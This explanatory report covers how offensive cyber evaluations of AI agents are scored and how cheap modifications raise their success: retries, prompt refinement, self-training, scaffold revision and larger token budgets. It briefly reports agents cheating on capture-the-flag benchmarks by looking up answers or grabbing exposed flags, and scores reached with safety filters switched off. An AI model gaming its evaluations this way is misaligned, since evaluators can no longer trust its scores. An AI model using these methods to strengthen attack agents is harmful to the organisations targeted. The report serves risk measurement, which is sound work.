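# Measuring the offensive cyber risk of AI agents that attackers can cheaply modify

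## What does a cyber evaluation measure, and what does a single score leave out?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can do offensive computer-security work, such as finding a flaw in a program, turning that flaw into a working attack, or moving through a company's network until it controls all of it. AI developers run these tests on new models, often with help from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or specialist firms such as Irregular. They use the results to judge how much a model could help an attacker and how much protection it needs. Readers often see the result as one number, such as the percentage of tasks solved.

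An attacker does not have to use the model the way the evaluator did. They can rewrite the prompts, change the software around the model, try fifty times and spend more on computing. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the attacker can also train it further. So it is an open question how much a test of one fixed set-up can show about a tool that attackers can alter so easily.

### Agents and scaffolds

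Cyber evaluations usually test an agent, which is a language model working in a loop where it issues a command, reads the result and continues towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness, supplies the prompts, carries out the commands, keeps a record and ends the loop. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, treats an agent as a core model, a memory and a scaffold. It counts how the agent plans, breaks up a task and chooses tools as parts of the scaffold.

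A configuration is one fixed choice of model version, prompt, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and compute budget. Two teams can test the same model in different configurations and get quite different results without either making a mistake.

### One run, from task to score

Some cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles whose solution is a secret string, the flag. For each task, the evaluator sets up an isolated computer and gives the agent a task description, some starter files, such as a program with a hidden weakness, and tools, typically a command line and a way to run short programs. The model reads the description and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds it and its output to the record, and returns the record to the model, which writes the next command. In a long run, the record can exceed what the model can read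 at once, and many scaffolds then replace the older part with a summary.

The loop stops when the agent submits the right flag or hits a limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with Irregular, lists the usual limits as caps on steps, tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), time and money. The cap on tokens for one attempt is called the token budget. These limits vary greatly between tests. Wei and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of commands by default. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI data from 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) capped the money spent on each run and did not tell the agents about the cap.

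The evaluator scores each run on a CTF task as 1 if the agent submits the correct flag and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores over runs and tasks.

### Three kinds of test

Many evaluations use CTF tasks because they need few resources to run and a program can check the answers. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It adds that even these tasks test skills only in isolation.

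A captured flag is good evidence that an agent's approach worked, but weaker evidence of what that approach was. The agent may have carried out the intended attack, stumbled on an exposed flag, recalled a published solution, looked one up or guessed. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that pass/fail scoring does not distinguish between these. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own records for such cases on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions. It found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. These cases were few, but they could not have been identified from the scores alone.

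A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI builds its ranges as chains of hosts, services and weaknesses, and starts the agent as an intruder who has just gained access. "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Success on a range shows that the agent can link skills and recover from its own errors. This ability is separate from skill at individual tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to perform them in sequence.

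Even on a cyber range, the score depends on what the evaluator counts. Mythos Preview took over the whole network of "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The same ten runs give a score of 30% if the evaluator counts full takeovers and 69% if it counts completed steps.

Until recently, AISI planted a route through its ranges for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

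Exploit-development benchmarks start from a known flaw. The agent must turn it into an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw to do something the software should forbid. *ExploitBench* (2026) treats this as a separate skill from making a program crash, which automated tools do routinely. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest such benchmark so far, built from 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours and one attempt to run its own code where it isn't authorized to.

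Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent captures a flag and a second AI system, acting as judge, confirms that it used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 passed the judge. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 passed. In the remaining cases the agents broke in through some other weakness, which a defender would still consider a successful attack. For Mythos Preview, an evaluator should therefore report 157 to show how dangerous one particular bug is, or 226 to show whether the agent can get in at all.

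### One agent, two scores

Language models work partly by chance, so the same agent can fail a task on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and many report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who needed it to score computer programs written by an early OpenAI model. If an agent makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed, then

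pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages this figure over the tasks.

Suppose an agent makes 12 runs at a task and succeeds in 3. Its chance of succeeding in a single attempt, pass@1, is 1 − C(9, 1)/C(12, 1) = 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, pass@5, is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(12, 5) = 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. The same agent gets both scores, which differ only because of the number of attempts allowed.

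Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@5 from the observed success rate of 0.25, as 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, gives a biased estimate. The calculation treats the five attempts as draws that can pick the same run twice, which makes the result too low on average. The better formula is also limited when runs are few. With 12 runs and 3 successes, it gives a pass@10 of exactly 1, because only nine runs failed and any group of ten must include a success. That value is an artefact of the small sample, and three successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

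Which of the two scores matters depends on the target. An attacker who has copied an encrypted file can work on it offline and start over as often as he likes, so pass@5, or pass@500, is the relevant figure. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses is what Wei and colleagues call a stateful environment, because it retains the effects of earlier actions and the attacker cannot reset it. They set k to 1 for such environments.

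An average over many tasks also doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across them. Suppose two agents each attempt four tasks 12 times. The first agent solves one task every time and the others never, while the second solves each task in 3 of its 12 runs. Both have a pass@1 of 0.25. With five attempts per task, the first agent's score stays at 0.25, while the second's rises to 0.84. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on a set of ten long attack scenarios but succeeded at least once on nine of them.

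### The choices behind a score

A score alone does not show how many attempts the model was allowed, or some of the evaluators' other choices. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations and found that the number of attempts, k, was 3 in the original Cybench paper, 10 in a joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's own document on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the seven tested what happens when an attacker keeps revising the prompt, reworks the scaffold or trains the model on its own successful attempts.

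The token budget matters at least as much, because agents solve more tasks when they can use more tokens. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for security work, says that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

Prompts, scaffolds and tools are harder to hold constant. Wang and colleagues ran each model in a recommended coding scaffold, usually the developer's own, so their table compares model-scaffold pairs. They gave all agents the same prompt except Mythos Preview, which received an extra file of instructions, and they supplied no specialised tools for finding or exploiting flaws. They say that better instructions or such tools might raise the success rates. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, also lists scaffold design and the set-up of the isolated test computer among the extra things that evaluators of agents must consider.

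Versions of a model that share a name can score differently. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version completed it in 3.

Safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls that limit misuse, change the score most. GPT-5.5 achieved its 120 successes on ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters switched off, under a programme for approved security researchers. When Wang and colleagues switched the default filters back on, the filters blocked the agent before its first use of a tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. The score of 120 is relevant to an attacker who can get round the filters, while the score of zero describes an ordinary user who asks plainly.

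Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show the most it can do, and under-elicitation is too little of that effort. Some under-elicitation is deliberate. To compare models over time, AISI limits one set of tasks to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues also chose simple methods, and present their results as a lower bound. Such methods are sensible for tracking progress, but they give a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

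### Capability and risk

Capability is what an agent can do in a test, while risk is the harm to expect from real attackers. Risk also depends on who has access to the agent, what they want, what they can afford and how well their targets defend themselves. Defences alone can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues turned on the standard protections of modern software in the tasks each agent had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

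Most tests also lack active defenders. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI notes that its ranges had none and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations with active defenders for much the same reason. A test can therefore overstate the risk, because a target without defenders is easier to attack than a real one, and also understate it, because the fixed configuration may make the agent weaker than the one an attacker would build. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

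### The envelope proposal

Under the proposal, evaluators would test an agent over a stated range of modifications and budgets that an attacker could plausibly manage, and report all the results together instead of one score from one configuration. Readers could then see how much the result changes and what budget each change requires.

Several groups have described versions of this idea under different names. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post on the Princeton study, Wei describes a "bubble" whose size depends on how much freedom an attacker has to improve the agent, and contrasts it with a "single pointwise value". AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, describes a capability curve, which traces how an agent's score rises with the compute it may spend on a task. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. This report uses "risk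 envelope" for the whole range of results. The term is broader than AISI's curve, which shows only the effect of compute. The Princeton group varied five things, and with less than $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on one set of CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to its starting rate.

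## What did the Princeton study find when it modified an agent for under $36?

Wei and colleagues released their study online in May 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a few hours of computing and no outside help. They report a gain of more than 40%, but nearly all of it can come from letting the agent try again, so its importance depends on whether a real target would allow a second try.

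### Why hacking suits trial and error

An attacker can usually tell immediately whether an attack has worked, which Wei and colleagues call having a strong verifier. A correctly decrypted message is readable, a forged digital signature either passes the check or fails it, and a successful attack on a database gives the attacker new data or privileges. An attacker can therefore let an agent fail a hundred times unattended and keep the one run that succeeds, whereas someone who uses a model to write an essay has to read every draft to find the best one.

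Retries cost money, but hackers can earn it back. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year. Companies also pay outside researchers who report flaws in their software, so people can earn money from the same skill legally. Someone who expects a large payout can afford to spend far more on computing for one task than most people would.

The study treats the verifiers in security tasks as perfect, but agents can pass some benchmark tasks by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) covers 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench. On five of them, every pass in the baseline condition came from cheating. A flag obtained that way satisfies the verifier but would not get an attacker into a real system. Extra attempts can therefore raise a score just by giving the agent more chances to cheat.

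### Targets that remember

Trial and error also works only if the attacker can start over. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or has many identical copies. Their examples are reverse-engineering a program on one's own computer and guessing the password behind a stolen hash (the scrambled form in which systems store passwords). In stateful environments, the attacker can't start over. Their examples include a login page that locks an account and a site that blocks the attacker's address after a clumsy attack on its database.

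An attacker can improve the agent during an attack on a non-stateful target, learning from each failure. A stateful target allows only one attempt, so the attacker has to make all the improvements beforehand on a substitute for the target.

The study similarly divides compute into deployment-time compute, which the attacker uses while the agent is working on the target, and adaptation-time compute, which the attacker uses beforehand to improve the agent. Improvements made beforehand can carry over to many targets, while compute used during an attack mostly helps with that task.

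### Eight GPU-hours and no outside help

The budget was 8 GPU-hours on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or less than $36 at Amazon's rental prices. Wei and colleagues ran their agent on four chips at once, so the budget lasted about two hours. They kept the budget very small to show that even minimal spending matters. In his blog post, Wei calls compute an imperfect but convenient way to measure how far an attacker can go. It leaves out, for example, the attacker's own time and skill.

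The imagined attacker could not use a stronger model, a human expert or hints. All improvement had to come from the model itself and from feedback on whether it had solved a task. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because outside knowledge would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the model. The rule also makes their results conservative because, as they point out, real attackers could let the agent browse the web, study its failures by hand or use more advanced training.

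Within these limits they tested five modifications, which they call degrees of freedom:

- **Repeated sampling** raises the number of attempts at a task.
- **More interaction rounds** lets the agent issue more commands within one attempt.
- **Prompt refinement** has the model revise the task message after a failed attempt, before the agent tries again.
- **Self-training** changes the model's weights by training it on the agent's own successful runs.
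- **Workflow refinement** leaves the weights alone and changes the scaffold, in particular how the agent plans and uses its tools.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats attempts and rounds as two separate budgets. With few attempts, the score mainly reflects how reliably an agent solves a task, while with many it shows whether the agent can solve the task at all within the allowed number of rounds.

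The first three modifications use deployment-time compute. Self-training and workflow refinement use adaptation-time compute and need practice tasks. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker can study the target in advance and build a copy to practise on.

### The experiment

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Its scaffold came from a group at New York University (NYU). Wei and colleagues removed the tool that let the agent give up.

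The study's main benchmark was InterCode CTF, which has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten tasks that the agent could not solve for technical reasons, such as a server that no longer existed. They split the other 90 into 54 development tasks for practice and 36 test tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. They also tried giving the agent extra attempts and extra rounds on two harder benchmarks, Cybench and NYU CTF, the second of which has 200 tasks from the university's annual competition.

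### What each modification added

With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent's average success rate on the 36 test tasks was 0.58, or about 21 tasks. A relative gain of 40% raises that to 0.81, or about 29 tasks, which is an increase of 23 percentage points.

The study's counts of failed tasks make it possible to compare the modifications:

| Configuration | What changes | When the attacker pays | Average number of tasks solved, out of 36 |
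|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, one attempt | Nothing | – | 19.8 to 20.9 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | Length of the attempt | During the attack | 20.9 |
| Ten plain attempts | Number of attempts | During the attack | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts with prompt refinement | Task message | During the attack | 29.3 |
| Self-training, one attempt | Model weights | Before the attack | 19.2 to 19.4 |
| Workflow refinement, one attempt | Scaffold | Before the attack | 22.6 to 22.8 |

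The range for the unmodified agent comes from two averages that Wei and colleagues give for what appears to be the same configuration. The ranges for self-training and workflow refinement each cover a shorter and a longer version of the method.

Only the two configurations with ten attempts come close to the headline gain. Ten attempts without prompt refinement raise the success rate from 0.58 to 0.81, a relative gain of 39%. Adding prompt refinement increases the number of tasks solved by 0.3, which is less than the 1.1-task difference between the two averages for the unmodified agent.

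Wei and colleagues nevertheless rank prompt refinement as the most dangerous of the five. It solved more tasks than plain retries at every number of attempts from two to ten, with the largest lead, 0.9 tasks, at five attempts. Each refinement takes extra computing, so 8 GPU-hours allows at most 15 refined attempts but up to 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues still found refinement ahead with that much computing. A lead of less than one task out of 36 is weak evidence for their ranking, though the ranking may well be right.

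Returns diminished quickly. The second plain attempt solved 3.6 more tasks on average, and the tenth solved 0.3 more. Wei and colleagues describe this pattern with a formula from earlier research on repeated sampling:

pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^(−b))

Here k is the number of attempts, a is negative and b is positive. The paper gives b as negative, apparently by mistake, since that would make the success rate fall with more attempts. With a = −0.54 and b = 0.40, the curve matches the agent's measured success rates of 0.58 for one attempt, 0.75 for five and 0.81 for ten.

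Extra rounds helped less as attempts got longer. Going from 10 rounds to 20 added 2.5 tasks, going from 20 to 30 added 1.1, and going beyond 40 added none. Agents often got stuck. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent produced the same output from the fifth round until the end.

The agent solved few tasks on the harder benchmarks. With 20 rounds, it solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6.5 of the 200 NYU CTF tasks. With 30 rounds, the averages were 2.5 and 6.8. Fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of rounds, but more ended because its output no longer followed the format the scaffold could read.

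Self-training had mixed results. Wei and colleagues trained the model on its 33 successful runs from a single pass through the development tasks. After five rounds of training, they report, the model did better than the original on the test tasks for every number of attempts. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to new tasks, at least to ones from the same competition. After ten rounds, its single-attempt score on the development tasks was higher still, but its scores over many attempts fell on both sets because its attempts had become less varied, which made retrying less useful.

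According to the study's failure counts, both trained versions solved slightly fewer test tasks than the original agent, and the longer training doubled the number of runs that ended with the agent repeating itself. These counts are hard to reconcile with the reported improvement, so the study gives only weak evidence that an attacker can improve a model this way for $36.

*unix-ctf* (2026), a later experiment with a different training method, also found gains in one area offset by losses in another. One trained version of a model solved 23 of the 100 InterCode tasks, the same number as before training. It solved three more tasks in reverse engineering and digital forensics combined, but three fewer in general skills. Another version, trained from a different starting point, solved 32.

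### What the 40% compares

The headline gain comes from comparing a score from several attempts with a baseline from one. *CT0* argues against putting such scores on the same axis, because the gap between them measures the extra computing. The comparison is fair for an attacker who can keep trying, such as one working on a stolen file.

The Princeton study shows less about how far developers' own tests fall short, because many of those tests already allow several attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, gives pass@12 scores from 16 runs per task. The Princeton agent's pass@10 score was 0.81, and prompt refinement would have raised it by less than one percentage point. The study is good evidence that a single-attempt score is too low for targets that allow retries, but much weaker evidence that cheap modifications add anything to a score that already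 includes them.

The percentage improvement also depends on the agent's initial score, because no score can exceed 1.00. An agent that starts at 0.58 can improve by at most 72%, and one that starts at 0.89 by at most 12%. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists single-attempt scores on 35 Cybench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 1.00. No modification can raise a perfect score, even if it makes the agent more dangerous on harder targets. Adding 40% to another model's result is therefore not a valid way to estimate what an attacker could achieve with it.

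InterCode was already an easy benchmark when the study came out. Five months earlier, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had reported solving 95% of 85 InterCode tasks in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, using OpenAI models, simple prompts and up to five attempts. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school tasks because they were too easy to help measure risk.

Turtayev and colleagues also measured the effect of retries alone. With ten attempts instead of one, GPT-4 went from 40 solved tasks to 53, a relative gain of 33%, and GPT-4o went from 26 to 43, a gain of 65%. The benefit of retrying therefore varied by a factor of two between models from the same company on the same benchmark. The researchers suspected that some of the tasks had been in the models' training data. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although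 seven of those tasks may just have been very easy.

Finally, 36 tasks is a small sample. The confidence intervals in Wei and colleagues include only the variation between runs of the same tasks, not the variation between different sets of tasks. Solving 29 of 36 is compatible with a success rate of about 65% to 90% on a larger pool of similar tasks.

### When only one attempt counts

For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues compare only single-attempt scores, and the gains are much smaller. Judging by the failure counts, workflow refinement did best, succeeding on about 63% of tasks compared with 55% to 58% for the unmodified agent, a gain of two or three tasks out of 36. Nine rounds of refinement, which would take about 20 GPU-hours at the study's rates, did no better than two. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours for a single training run, with no search for good settings. Wei and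 colleagues conclude that on a small budget the main danger comes from what attackers do during an attack, and that evaluators should assess the two kinds of environment separately.

Even these modest gains may overstate what an attacker would achieve against a real stateful target. The researchers represented such targets by counting only one attempt at ordinary InterCode tasks, which do not react to mistakes. In one run that the paper reproduces, the agent submitted a wrong flag, saw that it was wrong and later submitted the right one. A login page might have locked the account after the first mistake. The development tasks also came from the same competition as the test tasks, so they probably matched the test tasks more closely than an attacker's copy of a company's network, made from the outside, would match the real one.

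In other ways, the limit of one attempt is too strict. RAND observed one AI model exploiting the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. An attacker who does not care which company he breaks into can also try once at each of a thousand companies. For many real attacks, the right figure is probably between the single-attempt score and the score for unlimited retries.

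### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole study on a newer model. The closest test is *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used four more recent models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. It tested each model on NYU CTF, on a set of 33 penetration-testing exercises, and on two versions of a set of 40 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. This made four benchmarks and 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

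Averaged over the 16 combinations, the basic agent solved 21% of tasks in one attempt, 28% in four and 29% in sixteen. The relative gain from sixteen attempts was 38%, almost the same as the 39% from ten attempts in the Princeton study. The similarity is partly luck, because the gain ranged from 2% to 90% between combinations. Retries also helped less after the fourth attempt, adding only 1.4 percentage points by the sixteenth, while the Princeton agent gained 6.6 points between its fourth and tenth attempts. One likely reason is that a high-school benchmark contains many tasks that an agent can solve with some luck, while harder benchmarks contain more that it cannot solve in any number of attempts.

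Fan and colleagues then let the model revise its own scaffold after each failure, with the same limit of sixteen attempts per target. The average success rate rose to 43%, 13.6 percentage points above sixteen plain attempts, and the agents used 17.5% fewer tokens. This suggests that modifying an agent can achieve more than retrying, and the evidence is far stronger than in the Princeton study. Part of the difference may be that Fan and colleagues started with a deliberately minimal agent, which had plenty of room to improve. Their agents also learned from repeated failures against the target itself, so the result applies to targets that an attacker can reset.

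### Testing until the score stops rising

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least state how many attempts and rounds they allow, raise both until the score stops improving, and show that the score has levelled off. This costs little with a small model and would have prevented much of the confusion over single-attempt scores. How far the score keeps rising for stronger models with much larger budgets is a separate question.

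A score that has stopped rising with more attempts can still understate the models' ability. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the score levelled off at about 29%, and an evaluator who followed this advice on attempts might have taken that for the models' limit. The same models reached 43% once the scaffold could change. Evaluators therefore also need to report what they held fixed while they raised the number of attempts.

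Some developers now acknowledge the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that the model's score on capture-the-flag tasks depends as much on the harness as on the model, and warns that a stronger harness could raise it materially. The score may therefore be too low, but readers would need results from a stronger harness to know by how much.

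## How much more can an agent do when it is given more compute?

The Princeton agent stopped improving after 40 rounds of commands, so more compute would not have helped it within a single attempt. The leading models of late 2025 and 2026, by contrast, keep solving new cyber tasks after tens of millions of tokens, and in most published tests their scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped. The size of the gain is harder to establish because it depends on the model, the kind of task and how the agent uses its tokens.

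Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. The total grows quickly because an agent rereads its record before each command. In their own runs, the scaffold replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. An agent that read a record of that length before every command would use 50 million tokens in about 385 commands.

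### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run agents for long. According to AISI's March 2026 post with Irregular, many earlier models' performance levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their work, recover from failures and plan far ahead. The two organisations tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the agent). Both let the agents condense their earlier work so they could keep working.

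Success rates rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but they rose more for the newer ones, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the number in McFadyen and colleagues' data.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which on a logarithmic curve is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. Extra compute can therefore raise a low score substantially while the budget is small, but each further gain of the same size takes far more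 tokens than the last.

*Beyond Success Rate* provides independent evidence from Cybench, a public benchmark. It counts a task as solved at a given budget only if the agent spent no more than that on it. By this measure, offensive success rose steadily with spending. But on a defensive test, in which agents searched a company's monitoring data, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls.

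### Drawing the whole curve

An evaluator does not need a separate experiment for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue to a high limit and note how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. For run i and budget t, they define

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where sᵢ is the final score of the run (1 for a captured flag, 0 for a failure) and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it reached that score. The average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs is the success rate at budget t. Plotting it for every t gives the cumulative success curve.

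Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens in three of the runs, and fails in the other two. Its success rate is 20% with a limit of 1 million tokens per run, 40% with 4 million and 60% with 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would report 40%.

This method saves compute, but it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. An agent told it had only 2 million tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner. The curve also can't fall, because a success still counts however long the run continues, so the important features are how steeply it rises and where it stops rising.

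The cyber part of the study used results that AISI had already collected. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, attempted the CTF tasks. Five models attempted "The Last Ones", with five runs each of up to 100 million tokens. The agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no signal about partial progress.

### Testing whether the score has levelled off

To decide whether a curve is still rising at the limit, or cap, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

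g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the gain from the last doubling of tokens divided by log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, which converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61.5% at 50 million, g is about 5. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1.

All ten models were still rising on the CTF tasks. On "The Last Ones", three of the five were.

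These results show that the budgets were too small to find the models' limits, but they give little indication of how much higher the scores would go. A value of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling, from 25 million to 50 million tokens. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, one success adds 0.28 points, so two successes in that range are enough for a model's score to count as still rising. AISI's agents solved 8% of tasks only beyond 10 million tokens, which is better evidence that the late gains matter.

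The test is even more sensitive on the range. Five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps, and one extra step in one run after 50 million tokens gives a g of about 2. A plateau there means no run made further progress in the second half of its budget.

### "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens

To complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", an agent has to explore the network, steal login details, move between machines and finally copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI reports in its July 2026 post that no model it tested could complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

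AISI reported in May that, with up to 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%. The results do show that both models can achieve a full takeover, and an attacker who could start again would need few attempts. By the pass@k formula, three attempts by GPT-5.5 would include at least one full takeover about 71% of the time.

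More tokens did not make up for a weaker model. In AISI's April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with 100 million tokens, while the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22.

It is unclear whether 100 million tokens are enough to show what the strongest of these models can do. AISI found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit and expected it to keep improving with more tokens. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the later version had levelled off at a high score, short of the maximum. However, that plateau comes from only five runs, and a model that already completes most of the steps has less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, probably because the later steps were too hard for it.

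The number of runs behind a curve can also change along its length. AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each up to 100 million. The curves therefore have the least data at the largest token budgets, which matter most for a well-funded attacker.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them all in one long attempt, which McFadyen and colleagues call serial scaling, or divide them among several independent attempts, which they call parallel scaling. A long attempt gives the agent time to build on what it has found and repair its mistakes, while separate attempts let it start over when an approach fails.

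The researchers compared fewer, longer attempts with more, shorter ones by splitting the same total budget into one, two, five or ten attempts. They did this for software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions but not for the cyber tests, so their study doesn't directly show which approach works better for hacking.

The nearest comparison is probably TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each solved 72.0% of the tasks at least once, while one attempt of 10 million tokens solved 65.7%. Below a total of about 5 million tokens, a single long attempt did better, because each short attempt ended before the agent had got far enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the tokens across several attempts did better than a single attempt from a total of about 219,000 tokens, and eventually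 raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%.

If cyber tasks resemble TerminalBench, an agent first needs enough tokens to complete an attack, and extra attempts become useful after that. Long attempts also seem to be becoming more useful relative to repeated ones. On all five benchmarks, newer models generally gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts, and on TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with several shorter ones even at 10 million tokens.

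An agent's results can depend on how its compute budget is divided between attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on four open-ended benchmarks, none of them about security. After the agents had condensed their records a few times, they improved no faster than they would have with independent attempts. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. A cyber evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss a better one.

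An attacker can also combine the two approaches by making several long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues' cyber curves show the average result of one attempt, so an attacker who can make five attempts of 50 million tokens each, and can reset the target, should expect to do better than the curves show.

### What newer models do with the tokens

A higher curve can mean that a model solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately:

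- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- **Reliability** is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

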